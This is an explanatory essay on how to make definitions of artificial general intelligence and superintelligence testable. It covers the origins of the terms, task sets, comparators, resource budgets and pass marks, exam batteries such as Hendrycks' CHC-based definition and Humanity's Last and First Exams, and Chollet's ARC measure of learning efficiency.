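# Testable definitions of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

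## What a testable definition has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means artificial intelligence with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build AGI, and forecasters publish dates for its arrival, but these definitions don't settle whether a particular system qualifies. Two people can accept them and still disagree about what "roughly", "most" and "human" mean. Settling the question requires a criterion, which is a stated condition that a system meets or fails, specific enough for competent people to agree on the verdict.

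### Where the words come from

The idea predates the terms now in use. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". He set the bar this high because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can.

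The phrase "artificial general intelligence" seems to have first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud used it for AI systems that are at least as complex and as fast as a human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military job that had previously required a human mind, from managing a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious or resemble a brain, because his argument depended only on whether they could replace people.

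Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and a group of AI researchers coined the phrase again about five years later. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities and thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He has never been entirely happy with the name, partly because no real system is totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

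The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard account of superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, wrote instead of "every significant cognitive domain". The change would matter to a judge, because the earlier wording allows a few gaps in any fields, while the later wording allows none in the domains that somebody has decided are significant.

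### Breadth and level

All these definitions involve breadth, which is how many kinds of task a system can do at all, and level, which is how well it does them. A pocket calculator does arithmetic at a superhuman level but has almost no breadth. The first large language models, programs that learned from huge quantities of text to predict the next word, had breadth but a low level. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes them as barely articulate and yet general.

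Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes from this that AGI arrived years ago. He and Norvig made the case in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Earlier programs did only the jobs engineers had trained them to do. Language models could attempt tasks their designers had never envisioned, given a description or a few examples in the prompt, on almost any topic and in dozens of languages. The essay compares them with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow and unreliable by later standards. Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities in the process, because predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world.

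The psychologist Gary Marcus rejected the claim within days, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). Other objections have little to do with breadth. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet to learn. Goertzel complained that a 2026 model only did faster what he could already do himself, and lacked a creative spark. Bach is objecting to the amount of data needed for learning and Goertzel to the level of ability, so both could accept everything Agüera y Arcas says about breadth. His case on breadth is strong, but AGI in the usual sense also requires roughly human ability, and according to the essay itself, the models of 2023 invented court cases and got simple arithmetic wrong.

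Even breadth can mean several things. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. They include the variety of tasks a system performs, whether it can be trained for any task, regardless of what it can do today, and whether it copes with material unlike its training data. An early language model does very well if we count the tasks it will attempt, but how far it can go beyond its training is much more contested.

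Specifying a level of ability raises a similar problem, because there is no single human level to reach. The online essay *What are AGI and superintelligence?* gives two reasons. People differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of work, and machines may have some abilities without the others that accompany them in people. AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, far above people at some tasks and below them at others, so "human-level" may never describe all of a system's abilities at once.

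### Four slots

A testable definition has to specify four things. The *task set* is the range of tasks on which judges compare the system with people. The *comparator* is the person or group compared with the system, such as a median adult, an expert, a team or all of humanity. The *resource budget* is the time, computing power, attempts, tools and prior practice that each side may use. The *pass mark* is the score or win rate the system needs to meet the definition.

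The well-known definitions vary in how fully they specify these elements. The table compares three of them with the working definition in METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that tests what AI systems can do.

| Definition | Task set | Comparator | Resource budget | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever | Not stated | "Far surpass" |
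| Gubrud, 1997 | Industrial and military work that needs a human mind | Whoever would otherwise do the work | Not stated | Usable in that person's place |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Practically every field | The best human brains | Not stated | "Much smarter" |
| METR | Non-physical work, including projects that last months | An expert | Not stated, beyond the length of the projects | Automates the vast majority of the work |

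The resource budget is the slot that people most often leave empty, and the pass marks are mostly adverbs.

Filling in the slots can make a loose phrase such as "as smart as a human" testable. The tasks could be 100 written office tasks, such as summarising a report, finding the error in a spreadsheet or planning a trip within a budget. The comparator is the median performer on each task in a large sample of adults. Each side gets one hour per task, a single attempt and no outside help. The system passes if graders who don't know which work is whose rate its result at least as good as the comparator's on at least 80 of the 100 tasks. A system that achieves this on 86 tasks is, by this definition, as smart as a human.

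Now keep the system exactly as it is and alter one slot at a time.

- **Task set.** Swap 40 of the written tasks for ones that involve watching a video or learning an unfamiliar piece of software. The system matches the median adult on 52 of the 60 tasks that remain but on only 12 of the new ones. With 64 out of 100, it fails.
- **Comparator.** Replace the median adult with someone who does each task for a living. The system's count drops to 47.
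- **Resource budget.** Give both sides a week per task instead of an hour. People use the time to check and redo their work, while this system improves little after the first hour, and its count drops to 71.
- **Pass mark.** Ask for 95 tasks out of 100. The same 86 is now a failure.

Changing the time limit can also raise the system's score. If the professionals remain the comparator but have only five minutes a task, the score may well rise back above 80, because the system can finish a draft in less time than they need to read the instructions.

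Real measurements also change with the test conditions. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, discusses why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a required success rate of 50%, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. The model's score on one set of problems also varied by 37 percentage points depending on the interface it used. That interface is part of the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. If a resource budget does not specify the harness, the choice of harness can reverse many verdicts on whether a system qualifies.

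The budget should also cover prior practice. Bach's objection is that a model may not be general, whatever it can do, if it needed too much training data to learn to do it. Whether he is right depends on what people want from the concept, but anyone who agrees with him can add a limit on training data to the criterion and check which systems still meet it.

A testable definition also has to specify what kind of pass mark it uses. *Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) distinguishes performing better than all humans by a significant margin from performing better than all humans most of the time. Averaging across tasks causes more trouble, because a system that scores twice the human level on one task and a fifth of it on another averages 110% of human level. A pass mark based on the average therefore lets superb arithmetic make up for hopeless planning. Applying the pass mark to each task separately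 prevents this, and the two rules will often give different results for a system with uneven abilities.

### False passes and false failures

A precise criterion can still be wrong. It may admit a system that it should exclude (a false pass) or exclude one that it should admit (a false failure). These errors can be identified because people already know the right answer in some cases. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that present AI systems are generally intelligent. In the passages quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary but point out that no threshold is needed for paradigm cases such as a human being, who has general intelligence, and a pocket calculator, which lacks it. Any proposed criterion can therefore be checked against an ordinary person and a calculator. A criterion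 that demands top expert performance in every field would exclude the ordinary person and everyone else who has ever lived, so it cannot define "roughly human ability", though it may be a useful threshold for something else.

Bostrom ran a check of this sort on his own definition. Large companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, so a careless criterion might already count them as superintelligences. He excludes them partly because they are not intellects, and partly because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This second reason depends on the breadth of the task set, since the scientific community would pass a test limited to designing aircraft and sequencing genomes.

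In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible typed input, could in principle handle any task done through a keyboard, yet no one would call it intelligent. A memory limit in the resource budget would exclude the table, because it would have to be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin considers that reply irrelevant because he thinks the example proves that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. If so, no criterion about performance alone can be sufficient. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue instead that a good test should be sufficient by itself, and that if the wrong thing passes, the remedy is to amend the test. Their position is more workable for predicting what AI systems will be able to do, but Maudlin's objection still fully applies to treating a pass as proof of a mind.

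A criterion for superintelligence that requires beating every human at every task would wrongly exclude every possible system. Tic-tac-toe is the simplest example, since a competent player can always force a draw. Yudkowsky fixes this by requiring the system to be, in each domain, either far better than all humans or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better.

Other exclusions are disputed. Chen and his colleagues think a system shouldn't be denied general intelligence because it lacks a body, since people would credit a disembodied alien that communicated by radio. Another commenter, Daniel Story, replied that the same article defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and that controlling a body is arguably one of them. The two sides disagree about which tasks count, and they could settle this by stating whether the definition includes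 physical tasks.

Changing a criterion to reduce false passes usually increases false failures, and vice versa. A higher pass mark, for example, excludes more systems that don't meet the definition, but also more that do. The right balance depends on the use. Someone who wants early warning of a dangerous capability should accept some false passes, but someone about to pay out on a bet should not.

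### Definitions, measures and indicators

Much of the confusion about AGI comes from treating evidence of AGI as AGI itself. Medicine distinguishes a disease from the evidence for it. Influenza is defined as infection with a particular virus. A laboratory count of the virus in a swab is a measure, while a fever is only an indicator, because it often accompanies influenza but has many other causes.

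Agüera y Arcas and Norvig observe that when a person passes a well-made law exam, others reasonably assume that the person is competent at a range of related work and has all the ordinary human abilities. The assumption is sound because people who have some of these abilities usually have the others. Developers, however, may tune a model narrowly to the types of question on the test, and then the same score supports a much weaker conclusion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat this as a matter of external validity, which is whether a measurement corresponds to the real-world phenomenon it is supposed to capture. They are also sceptical of benchmarks built expressly to track progress towards AGI, since publicising a benchmark gives developers another score to chase. If they are right, a test that was initially a fair measure can become a poor indicator of wider ability once developers begin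 to aim at it.

Chen and his colleagues prefer to let evidence accumulate, as people do when they judge one another, rather than rely on a decisive test. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a system deserves the word "intelligent", but it doesn't give forecasters a specific event to date. An arbitrary line fixed in advance is more useful for forecasting, much as a voting age is useful even though people mature gradually.

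However, the line can make gradual progress look sudden. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig describe a test of five-digit arithmetic on which small models get every answer wrong and models above a certain size get most of them right. If the test also includes shorter sums and gives credit for partly correct answers, scores rise gradually with model size. The date on which a system "becomes able to do arithmetic" therefore depends partly on how the test is marked.

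The date in an AGI forecast depends on how the forecaster defines AGI. Suppose two forecasters expect the same future, in which AI matches the median adult on hour-long written tasks in 2028 and completes months-long expert projects in 2035. If one defines AGI by the first milestone and the other by the second, their forecasts will differ by seven years even though they agree about what will happen. Two people can also both forecast 2030 while meaning different things by AGI. This is probably more dangerous, because they think they agree and nobody notices the difference. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this an illusion of consensus.

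Public argument shows the same pattern. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* notes that experts dispute whether AGI is decades away or already achieved, and OpenAI's suggestion in September 2026 that it might have arrived did not end the dispute. Part of that spread must reflect real disagreement about the technology. Forecasters can find out how much by replacing the term "AGI" with a stated task set, comparator, resource budget and pass mark, and giving a date for when AI will meet that standard. If two forecasters use the same standard and still give different dates, the remaining difference is a disagreement about AI.

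## Passing examinations and ability tests designed by people

Under one proposed criterion for AGI, a system is generally intelligent if it passes the tests that schools, employers and psychologists have developed over more than a century to measure what people can do. The questions already exist, as do records of people's scores to compare the system's against. *AGIEval* (2023), an early collection of this kind, took questions from the American SAT, the LSAT for law schools and the gaokao, China's university entrance exam. It compared models' scores with those of the average test-taker and the top 1%.

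However, ordinary exams leave out many abilities that examiners take for granted. Law exams don't test whether students can recognise a friend's voice or remember yesterday's conversation, because they all can. Machines may not be able to, so a criterion for machines has to test such abilities too.

### A battery built from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. The paper bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which underlies nearly all the major IQ tests.

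The theory rests on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores go together. If people who are good at repeating strings of digits also tend to be good at repeating lists of words, an analyst may infer a single ability behind both. Researchers have used more than a century of such data to build a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

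Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the broad abilities and make each worth 10 of 100 points. The table shows one test from each domain and the points they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top mark in American Advanced Placement science exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
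| Mathematics | Solve algebra problems from school competitions | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
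| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a computer mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A system earns points by clearing thresholds. The pattern puzzles, known as Raven's matrices, are worth up to four points. A system takes the test twice, once with the puzzles described in words and once with pictures. Each time, it gets no points for a result below the human median, one for a result between the median and the 90th percentile, and two for a higher result. For visual reasoning, a system gets two points if it is proficient at everything on a list that includes mental rotation, folding and chart reading, and otherwise gets none. GPT-5 got none, so it fell short on at least one skill on the list, but not necessarily on all of them.

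The scores of zero for memory storage are more informative. Evaluators show the system a story, a face or a phone number, give it about 48 hours' worth of other experiences and then question it in a new session. The new session prevents the common workaround of keeping everything in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues class the context window as working memory and argue that relying on it takes too much computation and is too unreliable for work that builds on weeks of accumulated information.

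Their rules also forbid external tools such as internet search. The rules are less clear about whether a file of notes that the harness saves between sessions would count as a tool or as part of the system's memory, which could change the score by up to ten points.

A score of 100% is too strict a pass mark for "roughly human ability", because it would fail many people who have general intelligence. Full marks require competition-level algebra, multivariable calculus and a place in the top tenth on Raven's matrices, and few well-educated adults could manage all of this. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree does not guarantee it. A blind graduate would lose more than ten points, although nobody doubts that blind people have general intelligence.

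One remedy would be to give the whole battery to a large sample of graduates and base the pass mark on their results. The testers would need to record details about each participant. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) gives the example of ReliabilityBench, a question set that 189 people in the United States and Britain had taken. The data contained no such details, so nobody could pick out the graduates or any other reference group.

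The published scores are also old. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best result on an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Results on this index can't be converted into scores on the Hendrycks scale, but 57% is probably too low for the best current systems.

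Even so, the scale lets forecasters state their predictions precisely. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argued that most of the remaining progress towards AGI would take only ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimated a 50% chance that an AI system would score at least 95 by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### Averages and the weakest domain

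Because the ten domains have equal weights, the total score is their average, so a system can reach the threshold of 95 with full marks in nine domains and half marks in the tenth. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage would still score 90, even though it forgets everything it learns once a session ends. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example, compare the condition to amnesia, and recommend publishing every domain score along with the total.

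The main alternative is to score a system by its weakest domain. The forgetful system then gets 0, which puts it 60 points behind a system that scores 60% in every domain, instead of 30 points ahead as it is under the average. The online essay *General intelligence test* had earlier suggested something similar, defining a general intelligence as one that "doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment". The essay also says that people are stupid in a lot of domains, so a strict version of the rule would exclude them.

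At a pass mark of 100, averaging the domain scores and using the weakest domain's score always give the same result, because the average can't reach 100 unless every domain does. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore a weakest-domain rule. The choice between the two rules matters when people use the score to track progress, or when they adopt a lower pass mark, as Khoja did.

For tracking progress, the weakest domain works badly. It gives GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same score, zero, and would go on doing so until somebody fixed the memory problem. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise based on the generalised mean. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ, this is

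((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give low scores more influence: as p approaches 0 the result becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores), p = −1 gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score. Here is what happens to two invented systems:

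| Rule | Nine domains at 100, one at 10 | All ten domains at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 91 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 79 | 60 |
| Harmonic mean | 53 | 60 |
| Weakest domain | 10 | 60 |

Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 instead of picking one. GPT-5's score drops from 58% (one point above the current published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. Fourati notes that 24% is closer to GPT-5's marks on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but the two scales are unrelated, so there is no particular reason to expect their percentages to match.

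The geometric mean also depends on an arbitrary choice. A zero in any domain would make the whole mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to about 39%, even though a memory score of 1% is hardly better than none. For a yes-or-no criterion, a separate minimum for each domain seems easier to defend than any of these totals. Whoever sets the minimums has to say openly which weaknesses disqualify a system, and can allow blindness while ruling out amnesia.

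### How quickly the hard examinations fell

Other test designers looked for questions that almost no one could answer, and had to keep finding harder ones as models improved. According to the website Keep the Future Human, models reached about 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, and went from near-random guessing to expert level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

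The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI responded with Humanity's Last Exam. It has 2,500 questions, and *SCOPE* (2025) lists subjects ranging from topology and organic chemistry to linguistics and political science. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, according to the University of Sydney (2026), and the organisers rejected any question that a leading model could already answer. In early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%.

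The scores rose quickly. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think was still below 50%. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 57.2% by September 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Scores rose even faster on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, a result AGI Society also records.

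These results show a very large gain in expert knowledge and mathematical ability, but the scores on Humanity's Last Exam exaggerate it for two reasons. First, the organisers had removed every question that the models of the day could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low, and o1's 8% does not mean that it knew 8% of what experts know. Second, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools, while the 2025 models could not.

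A more basic problem with using either exam as a criterion for AGI is that neither has a suitable human baseline. The topologist who wrote one question would probably fail most of the linguistics, and an ordinary adult would score close to zero on either exam, so a low mark is not evidence against general intelligence. A high mark shows that a system can answer difficult questions with short, checkable answers, but it leaves most of the ten domains untested. GPT-5, for example, had full marks in mathematics but could not remember a phone number for two days.

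### Questions that people find easy

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) took the opposite approach and assembled 544 questions that people should find easy. One is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

The team started with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They kept those that were easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. Four people then tried each question using only pen and paper or a plain notepad, and the team kept it only if at least three solved it. The team also wrote close variants of every question, which changed names or layout but required the same reasoning. After quality checks, they had 136 families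 of four questions.

The best five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Under the stricter measure, a model gets credit for a family of four questions only if it answers all four correctly on each of four attempts. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three questions together.

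The study doesn't establish that the models are less reliable than people. On the questions that stayed in the exam, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the leading models' score on a single try. That figure overstates people's accuracy, because the team had already removed questions that two or more of the four people had missed. Across all 315 candidate questions, people were right 80.3% of the time. Many mistakes were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. Nobody measured whether a person could get sixteen right in a row, a limitation that Kelly and colleagues acknowledge. If human errors fell at random, a success rate of 90.8% would produce a perfect run about 21% of the time. People's errors presumably cluster too, so the true rate should be higher, but there is no reason to assume it would be 100%.

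The resource budget also affects the ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when its reasoning effort was set to low. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points because safety filters blocked some of its answers, which the team counted as failures. This scoring is reasonable for judging a product, but it mixes a company's policy into a measurement of ability.

### Contamination and saturation

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A student who has memorised last year's exam paper can get a good mark while understanding very little, and a model can memorise far more exam papers than any student. *General intelligence test* makes the broader point that if the questions are known in advance, somebody can always build a program that scores highly on them. A good result is therefore informative only if the system's designers couldn't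 have predicted the questions.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on material identical or very similar to the tests. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions or substitute similar ones and check whether the score drops. A system meets many of the thresholds in their battery only if it passes such checks. They also keep two sets of Raven's matrices private.

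Kelly and colleagues likewise published only 112 of their 544 questions. Outsiders can't check the withheld questions for mistakes. Those questions also aren't completely secret, because a company receives them whenever somebody runs the test on its servers.

New questions do not entirely remove the advantage of familiarity. In about 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, overlooking the detail the researchers had changed. An AI judge assigned these causes, so the percentage is approximate. This was not strictly contamination, because the altered puzzles were new, but the models were still relying on what they had seen before.

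Another problem is saturation, when leading systems all score so high that a test no longer separates them, as on FrontierMath Tier 4. A saturated test cannot measure further progress, but it can still serve as a criterion. A criterion only has to separate systems that pass from systems that fail, even if every leading system eventually passes.

Changing the pass mark can also make a nearly saturated test useful again. On a single try at Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points. When a model had to get all sixteen answers right, the lead grew to 29.4 points.

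### From a score to an ability

Even a test whose questions were not in a system's training data, and on which scores can still rise, measures only performance on those questions. A person's score supports wider conclusions, as in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's example of the law exam, because human mental abilities are correlated. But the evidence for those correlations comes from testing people, so it does not show that an AI system's score supports the same conclusions.

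On-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts how people do on other cognitive tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not necessarily hold for AI systems". They give all ten domains the same weight because they don't know which abilities matter most in a machine.

The doubt applies to the domains as well as the weights, because the domains also come from correlations among people. If recalling text and recalling sounds are separate abilities in machines, there is little reason to put both under working memory. GPT-5 scored two out of two points for textual working memory and zero out of two for auditory working memory. A factor analysis of AI systems might produce a different list of domains.

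Humanity's First Exam provides direct evidence that different types of question are difficult for people and for models. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 types of question by how often people got them right and by how often models did. The correlation between the rankings was −0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means exactly the reverse. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found particularly easy, were among the models' weakest types. Because the team chose questions that models had failed, the size of the reversal may be different for everyday questions. Even so, it would often be wrong to assume that a model that solves a hard logic problem can also count objects.

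Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high did not close the gap either. Its score on the sixteen-answer measure rose by 42.4 points in mathematics and symbol manipulation but by only 3.1 points in vision.

On the other side, Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many AI capabilities correlate closely with the computing power used to train the model, so models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. This correlation helps with comparing models, but it can't reveal a weakness that all of them share. If every model scores zero on memory storage, that score doesn't vary and so can't correlate with anything.

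Defenders of the battery can drop the inference and treat the ten domains as a checklist. AGI is defined by comparison with people, so a theory of human abilities is a sensible basis for choosing what goes on the list, whether or not machines are organised in the same way. A pass then shows only that the system can do the listed things. This defence is sound, but it gives up much of what people hope to learn from an AGI test. A pass would not show, for example, that the system could carry out a project lasting several months. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not directly predict automation.

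### Renewing the questions

Hendrycks and colleagues deal well with contamination and saturation because their definition consists of task descriptions, and the datasets they mention are only examples. In arithmetic, for instance, the requirement is to solve basic word problems. A score above 95% on the public dataset GSM8K is enough to show this, as long as memorisation does not explain the result. If the dataset leaks into training data, an evaluator can test the same ability with new problems. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat good results on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they expect evaluators to use the best tests available at the time.

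This flexibility makes agreement between graders less certain. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to arrive at their own estimates of a system's score, and they leave readers to decide whether the grading was reasonable. That works for a rough measure of progress but is awkward for a criterion, since two competent graders using different questions might disagree about whether the same system meets it.

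Replacement questions also have to be as hard as the old ones, or the same pass mark will represent a different level of ability. *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (2021) proposes trying each new question on a representative sample of people to establish its difficulty, then having several graders mark the answers and discarding the question if their marks vary too much. The sample would consist of adults with the same first language, because people in a broader group might fail a question only because of the language. A battery renewed in this way would need a separate calibration for each language. The examples that Hendrycks and colleagues give are all in English, and some are specific to the United States.

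Kelly and colleagues want the difficulty to increase as models improve. They expect the tasks that a model should never get wrong to eventually include mathematics and programming problems that are difficult for people. A rising standard makes sense for companies deciding whether to rely on a model. As a criterion for AGI, it would bring back the problem of moving goalposts that Hendrycks and colleagues set out to solve, and models could fall further behind the standard while getting better at everything on the test.

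## Learning unfamiliar tasks that people find easy

A high exam score shows that a system has a skill but not how it gained that skill, which François Chollet, a French AI researcher, thinks matters more. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor guide to this efficiency. ARC Prize, the foundation he later co-founded to run tests based on this idea, explains that a developer with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge can raise a system's skill while hiding how badly it copes with anything new. Joscha Bach's objection about training data is similar, and Chollet expressed the idea as a formula.

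### Chollet's measure

The measure rewards a system for becoming skilled at tasks that differ from what it practised, and divides the reward by the knowledge and practice it needed. In slightly simplified notation, a system's intelligence over a set of tasks is

I = average over tasks of [ w × S × Σ p(C) × D / (K + E) ]

- **S** is the level of skill the system reaches on a task, and **w** is the weight the tester gives that task.
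- **C** is a curriculum, a particular course of practice that gets the system to that level, and **p(C)** is its probability. The sum covers all such curricula.
- **D** is the generalisation difficulty, which is how far the task departs from the practice.
- **K** is the relevant knowledge the system had before it started.
- **E** is the relevant new information it received while practising.

D, K and E are fractions of the information in a solution, which is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the solution. If the shortest program that handles the practice examples also solves the whole task, D is zero. If that program doesn't help with the task, D is one.

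Suppose two systems both get full marks on a task (S and w are 1) after the only possible curriculum, with D = 0.6 and K = 0.1. The first needs E = 0.2 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second needs E = 1.1, more than the whole solution contains, because it often fails to learn from material the first time and has to see it again. It scores 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. A third system that practised on the test questions has D = 0, so it scores 0 even if it answers them all correctly.

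The formula also discounts inborn skill, as *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points out. A spider's web is intricate, but the spider hardly has to learn anything to build one.

Nobody can calculate this number for a real system, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given result. The Legg-Hutter score, an older measure that Chollet's builds on, has the same problem. Testers can only approximate what Chollet had in mind, by choosing tasks that need little prior knowledge, allow little practice and differ from anything the system has seen.

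A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also doubts the definition itself, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but questioning whether the everyday notion reduces to it. This doubt seems right. A doctor who took twice as long as her classmates to qualify may be just as good as they are, and anyone asking whether AI can replace doctors cares mainly about competence at the end of training. Learning efficiency matters more for generality, since developers can't train a system in advance for tasks that nobody has foreseen.

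### The practical rule

Chollet also gave a simpler rule for recognising AGI in December 2024, while discussing the results of OpenAI's o3 model on his test. He said AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) calls the remaining difference between people and AI the "residual gap", and it builds each new version of its test to measure that gap. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

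If people can do a task at the first attempt and an AI system with far more training can't, then either people learn more efficiently or they have knowledge that the system lacks. To rule out the second explanation, the foundation limits its tasks to ones that need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. This includes knowing that objects persist, that things can be inside or outside other things, and that some objects pursue goals. The tasks contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green meaning "go".

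### One puzzle

In the first two versions of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In a typical puzzle, the first pair of grids might show a ring of green cells on a black background, then the same ring with its inside turned yellow. A test-taker might guess that black cells next to green ones turn yellow. But the next pair contains a green ring with a gap in it, and nothing changes. In the third pair, two closed rings of different sizes both fill with yellow, so size doesn't matter. The rule must be to fill every region that green completely encloses. The test grid is larger and has several rings, some with gaps and some sharing a wall. The test-taker must draw the whole output, and one wrong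 cell makes the answer wrong.

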